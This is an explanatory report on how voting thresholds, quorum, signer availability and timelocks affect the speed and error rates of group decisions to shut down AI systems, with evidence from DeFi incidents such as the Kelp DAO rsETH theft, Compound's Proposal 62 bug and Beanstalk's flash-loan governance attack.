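# Voting and Speed in Decisions to Shut Down AI Systems

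## What is a collective shutdown decision, and why can it be slow?

A shutdown decision is collective when several people must agree before a running system is stopped. If the system is an artificial intelligence (AI), those people might be the directors of the company that operates it, the officials of a government agency or the members of an international body. Requiring their agreement protects against one person stopping the system by mistake or for private gain. Getting it takes time, though, and some AI failures do their damage within hours or minutes.

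A theft from Kelp DAO, an organisation that issues a cryptocurrency token called rsETH, is an example from outside AI. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, an attacker fooled Kelp's bridge, the software that moves rsETH between blockchains, into releasing 116,500 tokens. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), Kelp's emergency keyholders paused its core programs 46 minutes later, at 18:21. The attacker tried to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth roughly $100 million, at 18:26 and 18:28, and failed both times. According to the *rsETH Incident Report* (2026) from Aave, a lending service the attacker also used, these attempts failed because Kelp had frozen the address that was to receive the tokens. In both accounts Kelp's intervention stopped the second theft, and by The Block's timings the pause came five minutes before the attacker's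 next attempt.

Some of the proceeds had meanwhile reached Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council that can change the network's core software immediately if nine members sign. The council used this power to move 30,766 ether, about $71 million, out of the attacker's reach. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) puts that transaction at 03:35 UTC on 21 April, 58 hours after the theft. Not all of that time was spent collecting the nine signatures. Law enforcement gave the council information about the thief's identity, and Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes contributors preparing the transaction and the council checking it before anyone signed. Working out how long each step took would require a full timeline, which a commenter under that notice requested.

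How much time does reaching agreement take, and which rules shorten it without losing the protection it provides? Much of the evidence comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning lending, trading and similar services that run as programs on public blockchains. Groups there halt operations often and in public, and the blockchain records the time of each action, though how far these timings apply to AI is a separate question. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 exploits from 2016 to 2026, found 130 cases in which somebody had used an emergency mechanism, and verified the timing and outcome of 52.

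### The vocabulary

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count, so a nine-member board with a quorum of five can decide nothing when only four turn up. The approval threshold is the number who must vote yes, written k-of-n. People often confuse the two. For example, Lido, a service that pools deposits of ether, has a five-member group that can stop one of its tokens from moving to other blockchains once three members sign. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* page lists this "3/5" as a quorum, but it is an approval threshold.

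The threshold determines the blocking minority, which is the smallest number of members whose refusal or absence, even if they are only asleep, prevents a decision. If k of n members must approve, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. That is three people in Lido's group of five and four on Arbitrum's council of 12.

Lido's group works through a multisig, a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders have signed. Many multisigs serve a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, whose rules run as software on a blockchain and whose token holders vote on changes. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, an ordinary proposal in Arbitrum's DAO takes around five weeks if all goes smoothly. Such a process usually includes a timelock, a compulsory wait between the approval of a decision and its taking effect. On ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, ZK Nation's *Schedule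 3 ZKsync Security Council* makes an approved proposal wait three days, during which a body of guardians can veto it. That wait helps when a software upgrade hides something harmful, but it would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop.

A pause is a temporary, reversible stop of all or part of a system, unlike a permanent shutdown. Kelp's keyholders carried out a pause at 18:21. An emergency group is a small body with delegated power to pause or change a system without a full vote. Aave's emergency group, the Protocol Guardian, began freezing the rsETH markets at about 19:00 on the evening of the theft. Lewellen, writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, describes a similar "pause guardian" at the lending service Compound, where one designated person or a small multisig can halt particular functions without waiting for a council vote or a timelock.

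Elem and Talmon sort such arrangements by who can trigger them: a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated body with a mandate and usually a duty to report, or the voters as a whole. Keyholders and a delegated body may well use the same kind of multisig with the same threshold. They differ in whether anyone outside the group has set limits on it and can hold it to account.

### False halts and missed halts

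A group that can stop a system can make two kinds of error. A false halt is stopping a system that was not causing serious harm. A missed halt is failing to stop a harmful system, or stopping it too late to matter. A single stop can be partly a missed halt, as when Kelp's pause came too late for the first 116,500 tokens but in time for the next 40,000.

Clear cases of false halts are harder to find. The closest in Kelp's history came in April 2025, when a bug in its fee program created too many rsETH. Kelp paused deposits and withdrawals, and the forum post *rsETH precautionary freezing 30/04/2025* (2025) records that the Aave Protocol Guardian also froze rsETH across networks. By Kelp's account, no user lost money. But the bug was real, and nobody can say what would have happened without the freeze, so it is hard to tell whether the precaution was needed.

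The harm from stopping is easier to see, because it falls on bystanders even when the stop is right. On the evening of the Kelp theft, the firm KPK was managing the treasury of Balancer DAO, which held no rsETH directly. KPK's *rsETH Exploit* reports that the firm's first alert came at 18:54, and that by 19:07 Compound had already paused three markets, locking in the treasury's money. Two days later, Aave froze borrowing of a basic form of ether on several networks, including some the attacker had never touched. BlockSec counts more than $6.7 billion of reserves in the affected markets, and most of the people using them had never dealt with Kelp. A false halt would cause similar harm without preventing any loss.

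One reason people ask for more than one signature is that a pause can itself do harm. In a forum thread titled *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a developer argued for requiring two signers, both always on call, while a colleague wanted any one keyholder to be able to pause. The developer wrote that a pause at least denies people a service, and that a clever adversary could time one to hurt a particular party. A second signer might also catch an honest mistake.

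Another risk is capture, where an outsider or a faction gains control of the keys. Drift Protocol lost $285 million in early April 2026 after attackers spent weeks deceiving the signers of its multisig, according to Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO audit passed. $292M left anyway* (2026). Requiring more signatures means attackers have to deceive more people, though the Drift attack shows that a multisig can still fail. ENS, a DAO that runs a naming service for blockchain addresses, explains in its documentation that a higher threshold makes coordination harder and action slower, but lowers the risk of malicious use and better protects the DAO if a few signers are compromised. It suggests requiring four of eight signers.

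The main argument against requiring many signatures is that signers may be asleep or in distant time zones. Threshold Network's draft *Urgent Response and Multisig Signing Procedures* requires six of nine signers, spread across the Americas, Europe, Asia and Australia, to approve the use of powers such as a pause. The draft leaves open whether the target for urgent action should be 12, 24 or 48 hours. Even the shortest of these is much longer than the 51 minutes after which Kelp's attacker returned.

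Fear of capture can also be a reason for a low threshold. Lido has a second committee, which watches for malicious deposits, and any one of its guardians can halt them. The reason, according to the documentation of the Lido Council Daemon, the software those guardians run, is that one honest member is enough to protect users even if a large majority of the committee colludes. If stopping the system required a majority, a colluding majority could block the shutdown.

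### Where the time goes

Containment time is the time from the first credible alert until the harm stops. It has four parts:

- detecting the problem, which ends when the alert has reached someone who is supposed to respond;
- recognising it as serious;
- obtaining authority to act;
- carrying out the stop.

Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* gives a timeline that nearly fits this division. It covers Lido Earn, an investment product with money in rsETH-linked positions. The alert came at 18:53, the team identified the risks and agreed on a pause between 19:32 and 19:45, and deposits were turned off from 20:29. Of those 96 minutes, the team spent 39 working out what was going on, at most 13 agreeing, and 44 carrying out the decision. A handful of colleagues decided this without a formal vote, so the case is weak evidence of how long a board or a DAO would need. It does show that most of the delay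 can come before and after a group agrees.

Containment time does not account for harm done before the first alert. Lido's alert came 78 minutes after the theft. The Ronin Bridge theft of about $625 million in March 2022 went unnoticed for six days, according to Elem and Talmon, and no voting rule would have shortened that delay.

Voting rules directly lengthen only one of the four parts, obtaining authority. Their indirect effects are harder to determine. Each additional signer has to be persuaded that the problem is serious, so the group may go through recognition several times. But engineers can prepare the shutdown while members are still deliberating, in which case some of the voting time adds no delay.

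Published measurements rarely separate these stages. Elem and Talmon use two intervals. The first, which they call time-to-detect, runs from the first credible alert to the first attempt at containment, and the second runs from then until the pause or freeze executes. Time-to-detect includes recognition and most of the argument over authority as well as detection itself, so comparing it across groups can show that one kind of group is slower than another, but not how much of the difference is due to voting.

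The same authors offer a formula for what delay costs. For any emergency arrangement,

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all types of incident, of probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)

The standing cost is the trust a group loses because somebody holds the power at all, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Disruption is the harm that the stop does to bystanders. The formula shows that a day's delay does little harm when damage builds slowly and a great deal when it builds fast. However, it has no separate term for false halts, and it assumes that damage accrues at a steady rate. Kelp's bridge lost $292 million in a single transaction, then nothing for 51 minutes, then very nearly another $100 million. When losses come in bursts like this, the value of a stop depends on whether it arrives before the next loss.

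A group can also lose time before any vote begins if it has to work out during the incident whose decision it is. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields about AI. Of these, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour. If an AI system caused serious harm, 20 percent did not know who in their organisation would be responsible. These answers are people's impressions, and nobody timed a halt. In later commentary on the poll, ISACA treated the gap as a basic failure of readiness and said an organisation should be able to answer quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

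### Stopping, keeping stopped and restarting

A stop involves up to three decisions, and each can have its own threshold. In October 2025, any one of five keyholders could pause Kelp's deposit pool on Plasma, a new blockchain, but restarting it took three of six. *Onboard wrsETH to Aave v3 Plasma Instance*, a review by LlamaRisk, a risk adviser to Aave, gives these figures and adds that every signer belonged to Kelp's core team. Requiring fewer people to pause than to restart makes missed halts less likely but false halts more likely. One careless or malicious keyholder could stop the pool alone, and three people would then have to agree to restart it.

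ZKsync's 12-member Security Council can order a "soft freeze" of up to 12 hours. The number of signatures required for this can be set from one to nine (OpenZeppelin, 2024). A "hard freeze" of up to seven days requires nine signatures, as does lifting either freeze early. An emergency upgrade to repair the fault requires approval from nine council members, five guardians and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation.

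The expiry times matter as much as the thresholds because they determine what happens when people fail to agree. If the council cannot collect nine signatures during a soft freeze, the system restarts after 12 hours whether or not anyone has fixed it. During a hard freeze, the system stays stopped by default, so four members who decline to sign can keep everything stopped for the rest of the week.

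Undoing a stop can take far longer than making it. Only a decision of the whole DAO could release the ether that Arbitrum's council froze in April. In early May a preliminary vote went 90.96 percent in favour of releasing it to a fund for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves $70M ETH release* explained that a three-day delay, a binding vote of 14 to 16 days and an eight-day wait would follow. By then a court had also placed a restraint on the ether on behalf of people holding old judgments against North Korea. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* later reported that the court would allow the binding vote, provided that the restraint still applied once the ether passed to its new holder.

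### What makes a stop legitimate

For the purposes of these rules, a stop is legitimate if the people who ordered it already had the authority to do so, they give their reasons, and somebody can reverse it. Because the reasons and any reversal can come after the stop, a small group can act quickly and still be answerable.

Arbitrum's freeze does fairly well on this test. The council held a standing mandate, published what it had done along with the transactions, and left the release of the money to a vote. The replies to its notice were mostly grateful, but several asked exactly when the council may do this. One commenter noted that there were no published criteria and asked for a policy on what justifies bypassing a vote, who can request it, and what the council must report afterwards. BlockSec raised a more fundamental objection, that the method could in principle move anything held at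 any address on the network, and only custom, not code, restricts its use to thieves. So although the council had its authority in advance, that authority sets very few limits on what it can do.

The ENS security council, by contrast, can only cancel transactions waiting in the timelock, and anyone may revoke that power after two years.

Expiry dates like that one address an old worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon take this point from constitutional law and cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. They also tried to measure acceptance of interventions by running a word-scoring program over 271 forum and social media posts about them. The average score was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1. They read this as a tendency to accept emergency action, which seems generous for a score so close to zero, and approval is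 different from authority. They have better evidence in how groups behaved after interventions. After the emergency multisig of StakeWise, another service that pools ether, recovered $20.7 million from a thief in November 2025, the team called a vote on giving up the powers it had just used.

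## How does the number of required votes change speed and error?

Arbitrum's Security Council needs signatures from nine of its 12 members. If it needed only three, it would act sooner and make different mistakes. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how much sooner it would act and which mistakes it would make.

### Waiting for the last signature

Suppose someone alerts all n members of a group at once and every member will eventually say yes. Each member's delay is independent of the others' and follows an exponential distribution with mean m. An exponential delay has no memory, so a member who has been silent for an hour is exactly as likely to answer in the next minute as one whose phone has just rung. With n people who might answer, the first yes takes m/n on average. That leaves n − 1 people, all in effect starting afresh, so the second yes takes a further m/(n − 1). Adding up the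 gaps as far as the k-th yes gives

expected wait = m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

Statisticians call the underlying result the Rényi representation, and Viharos, in *Generalized Rényi statistics*, sets it out in general form.

Suppose a group has 12 members who each need an average of two hours to vote yes, a figure assumed here rather than measured. Getting one yes takes 10 minutes, three take about 33 minutes, nine take about 2 hours 32 minutes, and all 12 take about 6 hours 12 minutes. The wait between the eleventh yes and the twelfth is two hours, about as long as the first eight take together, because the group is then waiting for one particular person.

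The share of members who must agree affects speed more than the size of the group does. On the same assumption, getting yes votes from three of four members takes 2 hours 10 minutes, and getting them from 75 of 100 takes 2 hours 45 minutes. Enlarging a group makes it faster only if the number of required votes stays the same. Getting three yes votes takes 94 minutes in a group of five and 33 minutes in a group of 12.

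The number of required votes also affects the chance of meeting a deadline, which averages don't show. The group that needs three votes gets them within an hour 91 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for the group that needs nine.

### Absent members and mistaken ones

Some members will not answer at all. If each member can be reached independently with probability 0.8, the binomial probability of reaching at least nine of 12 is about 79 percent. A group that needs nine votes would therefore be unable to act in roughly one emergency in five, however obvious the danger.

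Absences also slow the group when it can still act. Collecting nine votes takes 3 hours 51 minutes on average when ten members are reachable, and 5 hours 39 minutes when exactly nine are. Better availability helps a great deal. If a duty rota raised each member's reachability from 0.8 to 0.9, the group could reach nine members 97 percent of the time without changing the threshold.

Low thresholds make needless shutdowns more likely. Suppose that in a false alarm each member independently has a 0.05 probability of wrongly voting to stop. The chance that at least one of 12 members does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, while the chance that three or more do is about 2 percent. With one false alarm a month, a group that needs only one vote would halt the system needlessly five or six times a year, while a group that needs three would do so about once in four years.

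| Votes needed from 12 | Average wait if all are reachable | Chance of reaching enough members | Chance that a false alarm causes a halt | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | over 99.9% | 46% | 12 |
| 3 | 33 min | over 99.9% | 2% | 10 |
| 5 | 1 h 1 min | 99.9% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 7 | 1 h 38 min | 98% | under 0.001% | 6 |
| 9 | 2 h 32 min | 79% | under 0.001% | 4 |
| 12 | 6 h 12 min | 7% | under 0.001% | 1 |

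On these assumptions, the first few extra votes provide almost all the protection against honest mistakes. Raising the requirement from one vote to three removes most false halts and adds 23 minutes. Raising it from three to nine adds another two hours and removes very few more, because few false halts remain at three votes.

### Condorcet, and Sah and Stiglitz

The oldest mathematical argument for asking many people is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct one. The chance that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is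 right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 78 percent of the time, and one among 11 members is right 92 percent of the time.

Condorcet's theorem does not account for time, and it counts a false halt and a missed halt as the same kind of error. Because real emergencies are rare, a member who hardly ever raises a false alarm can have high overall accuracy while missing most emergencies. If each of 11 members recognises only 40 percent of real emergencies, a majority will vote to stop a harmful system just 25 percent of the time. A rule that needed only three votes would stop it 88 percent of the time.

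The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, kept the two errors apart and let the threshold vary. They were writing about firms that accept or reject projects, but "stop the system" can stand in for the project. Let p₁ be the probability that a member votes to stop a harmful system and p₂ the probability that the same member votes to stop a harmless one. For either value of p, the probability that the group stops the system is

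h(p) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. So h(p₁) is the chance of a correct stop and h(p₂) the chance of a false halt. Both fall as k rises, which means that every extra vote a group demands buys fewer false halts with more missed ones.

Sah and Stiglitz also worked out where to stop raising the threshold. The best k is the smallest number of yes votes that would justify a halt if exactly that many came in. In symbols, it is the smallest k for which

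(p₁/p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β

Here β is the odds that the alarm is false, multiplied by the harm a false halt causes and divided by the harm a correct halt prevents. When most alarms are false or false halts do a lot of harm, β is large and the group should require more votes. A larger group should also require more votes, but less than one extra vote per added member.

With 12 members, p₁ = 0.8 (counting members who can't be reached as voting no) and p₂ = 0.05, the best threshold at β = 1 is five votes. For nine to be the best threshold, β would have to exceed eight million. It is hard to imagine an alarm so doubtful, or a halt so damaging, that β would be that high. So if members err independently and at roughly these rates, the risk of honest error cannot justify requiring nine of 12 votes. The justification would have to be the risk of capture, or of members making the same mistake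 together.

Sah and Stiglitz considered committees, in which everyone judges a proposal at once, and two kinds of organisation that judge it in sequence. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes up level by level and every level must approve it, as when an engineer in a company must persuade a manager, who must then persuade an executive. In a polyarchy, a proposal goes from one unit to the next until one approves it.

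In their short discussion of delay, they rank committees as fastest and hierarchies as slowest. At two hours a step, a chain of three approvals takes six hours. Asking the same three people at once and requiring all of them to agree takes 3 hours 40 minutes. Contacting everyone at once can save an organisation hours without reducing the number of approvals it requires.

In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. But their conclusion concerned ordinary investment projects, and it would apply to shutdowns only where most alarms are real or false halts do little harm.

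Both papers mostly treat a member's error rates as fixed, whatever the voting rule. In practice, a group that needs more votes may also examine the evidence more carefully. *Deliberating collective decisions* models a committee that can vote or keep gathering information at each step. In that model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule gives impatient members more influence. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar choices in the laboratory. Groups under majority rule decided faster and less accurately, and participants did better overall under unanimity.

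The waiting-time formula understates the delay from a high threshold because it counts only the time people take to reply. The false-halt figures may also understate the benefit, since they leave out the extra care people take when the threshold is high. Whether that care is worth the delay depends on how much damage the system does while the group thinks, and a laboratory result is not enough to decide that.

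### When members fail together

All these calculations treat the members as independent, but members of a real emergency group mostly are not, even with secret ballots. According to the Stanford entry, votes can be correlated without voters influencing each other, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe voter independence as notoriously violated. They proved a replacement theorem in which large groups are still better than small ones but remain fallible, because even a huge group can be no better than the evidence its members share.

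A small change to the false-alarm example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 5 percent of false alarms the monitoring system everyone relies on is misleading, and each member then votes to stop with probability 0.8. In the other 95 percent, each member votes to stop with probability of about 0.01. Each member's overall error rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of a false halt is now 16 percent if one vote is required, 5 percent if three are and 4 percent if nine are. Raising the threshold from three to nine lowers the chance by only one percentage point, because when the shared evidence is wrong, nine votes to stop are nearly as likely as three. Adding a second source of evidence would help more than requiring six more votes.

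Members' delays are not independent if they sleep at the same time. If all 12 members live in one time zone and sleep for eight hours, a third of alerts sent at random times arrive while everyone is asleep, on average four hours before they wake. The average wait for one yes then rises from 10 minutes to about an hour and a half. Spreading the members evenly over three time zones eight hours apart fixes this for low thresholds, because eight people are always awake and one yes takes an average of 15 minutes at any hour. A nine-vote rule would still fail at every hour unless somebody woke up, since the four sleeping members are just enough to block a decision.

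People also respond to one another during a discussion. Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019) fitted several models to records of jury votes and deliberation times. In the best-fitting model, jurors influence each other and grow steadily more attached to their own opinions. If an emergency group behaves the same way, early agreement will come faster than the formula predicts, and the last few votes needed for a high threshold will probably come more slowly.

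The voting rule may also change how members vote. A vote changes the outcome only when it is the deciding one, and the Stanford entry describes how this might lead a juror to vote against their own belief. Under a one-vote rule, a member's vote is decisive only if the other 11 have stayed silent, and their silence is some evidence that the alarm is false. Members who think this way will cause fewer false halts than the 46 percent in the table, but in a real emergency all 12 could hold back for the same reason. According to the entry, real voters probably don't strategise much, so a one-vote rule won't necessarily fail this way, but the possibility is a reason to rehearse the rule before relying on it.

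### What a delay costs

Elem and Talmon propose a cost formula that converts waiting time into money by multiplying containment time by the damage rate. A higher voting threshold increases containment time, and their incident data show that full votes take far longer than decisions by small groups. The formula also includes the disruption caused by the stop and the standing cost of holding the power to stop the system.

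Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost by multiplying the project's market value by a discount for the risk that the power creates, and by one minus the community's average sentiment score. They measured an average score of +0.028, which lowers the estimate by only 2.8%. For a given market value, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the discount, which the designer has to guess.

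They count the disruption once per incident, because stretching a pause from one hour to three does not triple the number of people it affects. But those people lose access for three times as long, which matters a lot to anyone who needs their money that day. Their suggested estimate makes the problem worse, because it counts only one minute of trading volume however long the pause lasts. It multiplies the share of the system affected by daily trading volume and by a factor for the community's culture, then divides by the 1,440 minutes in a day.

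Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that does $1 million of damage an hour, and that stopping the system causes $500,000 of disruption. Before adding the standing cost, the formula gives an expected cost of about $105,000 a year for a group that needs three of 12 votes and about $304,000 for one that needs nine. The higher threshold is worth having only if it lowers the standing cost by at least $199,000 a year. Elem and Talmon say that the standing cost and the disruption are aids to thinking, and that a designer cannot estimate them with much confidence. They also leave out negotiation and legal pressure, which sometimes determine how much money is recovered.

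### Three ways for damage to grow

The formula uses a steady rate of damage, so the average loss depends only on the average wait. This works well for some failures, such as a slow leak of funds or a service that gives every customer the same wrong answer. If the loss is $10 million an hour, the three-vote group loses $5.5 million on average before it acts, and the nine-vote group loses $25.4 million.

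Other losses are instantaneous. If a thief takes $100 million in one transaction before the alert, both groups lose $100 million however quickly they vote. A fast group can still prevent a second theft. If the thief tries to take another $100 million an hour after the alert, the expected second loss is $9 million for the three-vote group and $99 million for the nine-vote group, because the nine-vote group is much less likely to act within the hour.

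Elem and Talmon recommend councils (small groups of keyholders) to defend against flash-loan attacks, in which the attacker borrows and repays a large sum within a single transaction. This advice seems mistaken for the first attack, because even one person would have no time to respond before the transaction ended. Only automatic checks or keeping less money at risk could limit that attack.

A slow group is most dangerous when damage accelerates. Suppose the first half-hour costs $1 million and each later half-hour costs twice as much as the one before, so total losses reach $3 million after an hour and $7 million after an hour and a half. If each group took exactly its average time, the three-vote group would lose $1.1 million and the nine-vote group $33 million. But waits vary, and when damage grows this fast, an occasional long wait costs far more than a short one saves. The expected losses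 are therefore higher, at $1.4 million for the three-vote group and $119 million for the nine-vote group.

Somebody who measured losses in the first half-hour and assumed they would continue at $2 million an hour would have predicted a loss of only $5.1 million for the nine-vote group. If all 12 votes were required, the expected loss in this model would be infinite, though a real loss would stop growing once there was nothing left to lose.

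A slower group can still be the better choice. It is better when the false halts it avoids are worth more than the damage done during the extra wait, or

chance that the alarm is false × reduction in false halts × cost of a false halt > chance that the alarm is real × extra damage from waiting

Suppose one alarm in ten is real and a false halt costs $1 million. With independent members, requiring three votes instead of one saves about $396,000 in false halts per alarm. The extra 23 minutes cost less than that unless a real incident does more than about $10 million of damage an hour. Requiring nine votes instead of three saves only another $17,600 per alarm, which justifies the added delay only if a real incident does less than about $88,000 of damage an hour. This threshold ignores emergencies in which nine members cannot be reached.

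With the accelerating losses above, moving from one vote to three costs an extra $110,000 per alarm and is still worthwhile, while moving from three to nine costs an extra $11.7 million. These results depend on the members' independence. If they share misleading evidence, as in the earlier example, moving from one vote to three saves only about $102,000 per alarm, less than the added cost, so a single vote is slightly better. When all the damage happens before the alert and no repeat is likely, a faster decision has no benefit, and the more accurate group is always better.

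### Capture and obstruction

Fear of dishonesty may justify a high threshold, even if honest error rarely does. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) calculated the trade-off for councils like Arbitrum's. He was writing about networks built on top of Ethereum, where a proof system checks transactions and a council can override the result. He assumed that each council member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken", which covers both signing something wrong and failing to sign something right.

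In a council that needs four of seven votes, four broken members can either force a bad decision or block a good one, and the chance of having that many is 0.27 percent. Raising the requirement to six of eight cuts the chance of a forced bad decision to about 0.002 percent, which is more than a hundred times lower. But three broken members can now prevent the council from acting, and the chance of that is 3.8 percent, about 14 times the chance of a blocked decision in the smaller council.

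If each member of a group of 12 has the same 10 percent chance of being broken, there is an 11 percent chance that at least three are broken and about one chance in six million that at least nine are. How much this difference matters depends on what the signatures can do. Three dishonest members who can only pause a system can cause a false halt. If they can also rewrite its software or move its money, they can steal everything in it, which is a much stronger reason to require nine.

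Buterin notes that real failures are not independent, since members can collude, or an attacker can coerce or hack them all in the same way. An attacker who chooses targets will also target the weakest members first. The probabilities mean little against such an attacker, and it is safer to count how many people the attacker would need. The networks Buterin describes must therefore have enough members from outside the main organisation to form a blocking minority. Buterin calls this safeguard far from perfect.

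A member who opposes the shutdown can help block it by not responding, because a missing vote has the same effect as a refusal. Under the nine-of-12 rule, if each member is reachable with probability 0.8, the chance of collecting nine votes is 79 percent. It falls to 62 percent if one member refuses to sign and to 38 percent if two do. Those members never have to give a reason, and nobody else can tell whether they refused or were unreachable.

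One way around this is to use different thresholds for different powers. L2BEAT, a group that rates these networks, requires in its *Stage 1 requirements update* that nobody be able to block withdrawals indefinitely without compromising at least 75 percent of the council. The same rules let fewer than a quarter of the members take certain protective actions. Buterin similarly proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which gives the others time to collect six signatures. But if each member has a 10 percent chance of being broken, as Buterin assumes, the chance that at least one of eight is broken is 57 percent. A group that gives every member this power should expect somebody to misuse it or use it by mistake, and should make sure that its users can tolerate a needless two-week delay.

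## What have voting delays cost, and what have they prevented, in DAOs?

A vote of all a DAO's token holders is slow mostly by design, whereas an emergency council is slow because its members sleep, travel and argue. The DAO's software usually makes a proposal wait before voting opens, keeps the vote open for several days and then delays the result with a timelock. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the rules of 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. Half of them voted on the blockchain itself, where a result can take effect without anyone's permission. In nine of those, an approved proposal could take effect immediately, and in the rest it waited between one and three days.

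These waits give holders time to read a proposal, vote against it or take their money out before it takes effect. But they also delay proposals meant to stop a loss. Waits that were too long and the lack of any wait have each cost DAOs tens of millions of dollars.

### A repair that took nine days

Compound rewards users of its lending service with a token called COMP, which also gives holders the right to vote. According to Blockworks, the company that built the service introduced reviews, votes and a timelock to hand control to the token holders. On 21 September 2021, a contributor submitted Proposal 62, which changed how the software divided the rewards. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September (Compound, 2021). In those eight days, nobody spotted a bug in the new code that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

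Nobody could switch the payouts off, either. In The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021), Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that any change would take seven days. The process involved a two-day review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock.

A holder known as Arr00 submitted a stopgap, Proposal 63, within hours. It would have turned off all COMP rewards until somebody wrote a proper repair, and 87 percent of the votes cast were in favour. It would also have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP, so Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October, after voting had closed. A narrower repair, Proposal 64, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the leak began. The voting process took seven of those days, and preparing the repair presumably took the other two.

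Meanwhile, the potential loss kept growing, because a separate reserve accumulated half a COMP with every new block. Any user could release the reserve to the faulty program by running a particular function. Rekt's *Compound* reports that nobody had done so for about two months, so the reserve held more than 200,000 COMP, worth about $68 million. The team could only hope that nobody would notice. Three and a half days after the bug appeared, somebody ran the function, and the faulty program could give away those tokens too.

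According to Compound's figures from mid-October, users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and returned 163,000. Another 130,000 had been exposed, but nobody took it. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* values COMP at about $331 a token, so the 200,000 not returned were worth about $66 million. The $162 million in the headline is close to the value of all the exposed tokens, including those that users returned or never took.

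Leshner at first thought that the bug put only 280,000 COMP at risk. If he was right, at least 83,000 of the tokens that users wrongly claimed, worth about $27 million, must have come from the second supply. A faster vote that allowed a repair within three days would have saved those tokens. It would have done little about the $70 million that users had already taken by 1 October, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two Day Wait Remains*. Saving much of that would have required stopping the payouts within hours.

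Delay was a bigger problem here than disagreement. Arr00 wrote the stopgap almost at once and a large majority supported it, but it could not have taken effect until about a week after the bug appeared, well after the second supply had begun to leak. Tally, which runs a website for DAO voting, concluded that the long process had significantly hampered the response. Its newsletter suggested that shorter delays might make sense while a few large holders still dominated many DAOs, because their dominance made it harder for a hostile outsider to win a vote.

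### Borrowed votes

A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. A transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so if the borrower cannot repay, the loan is never made. Anyone who can pay the fee can therefore briefly control a very large sum. If a DAO gives votes to whoever holds its tokens when votes are counted, the borrower can briefly control those votes too.

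Beanstalk, which issued a currency called Bean that was meant to stay at one dollar, normally let a proposal take effect only after voting closed. Under its emergency rule, a proposal could take effect as soon as it had two-thirds of the votes, provided a day had passed since it was submitted. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, describes how an attacker used this rule. On 16 April 2022 the attacker submitted one proposal to hand over Beanstalk's funds and another to give $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, deposited it in Beanstalk to gain two-thirds of the votes, passed both proposals and repaid the loans.

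Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the attack happened at about 12:24 UTC and that the attacker stole about $77 million. Other accounts give a total of about $182 million, which includes Beans that the team later destroyed.

Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the vote. During it, the hostile proposal had very little support, so it was easy to overlook. When the votes arrived, it took effect before anyone could respond. A delay after the vote, with a fresh count at the end, would have made the flash loan useless, because the attacker had to return the money within the same transaction. Even a few hours might have been enough, since the team learned of the attack immediately and then disabled voting.

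The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes a statement in which the team blamed the software's method of counting votes, which had no protection against flash loans. Counting only the votes people held before the proposal appeared would have defeated this attack without slowing a real emergency vote, but it would not have stopped someone who bought the tokens in advance.

The emergency route was dangerous mainly because a two-thirds majority could use it to pass anything, including a transfer of all the money. If the route had allowed only a pause, the attacker could have used the borrowed billion only to force an unwarranted pause. Beanstalk later replaced token voting with a multisig.

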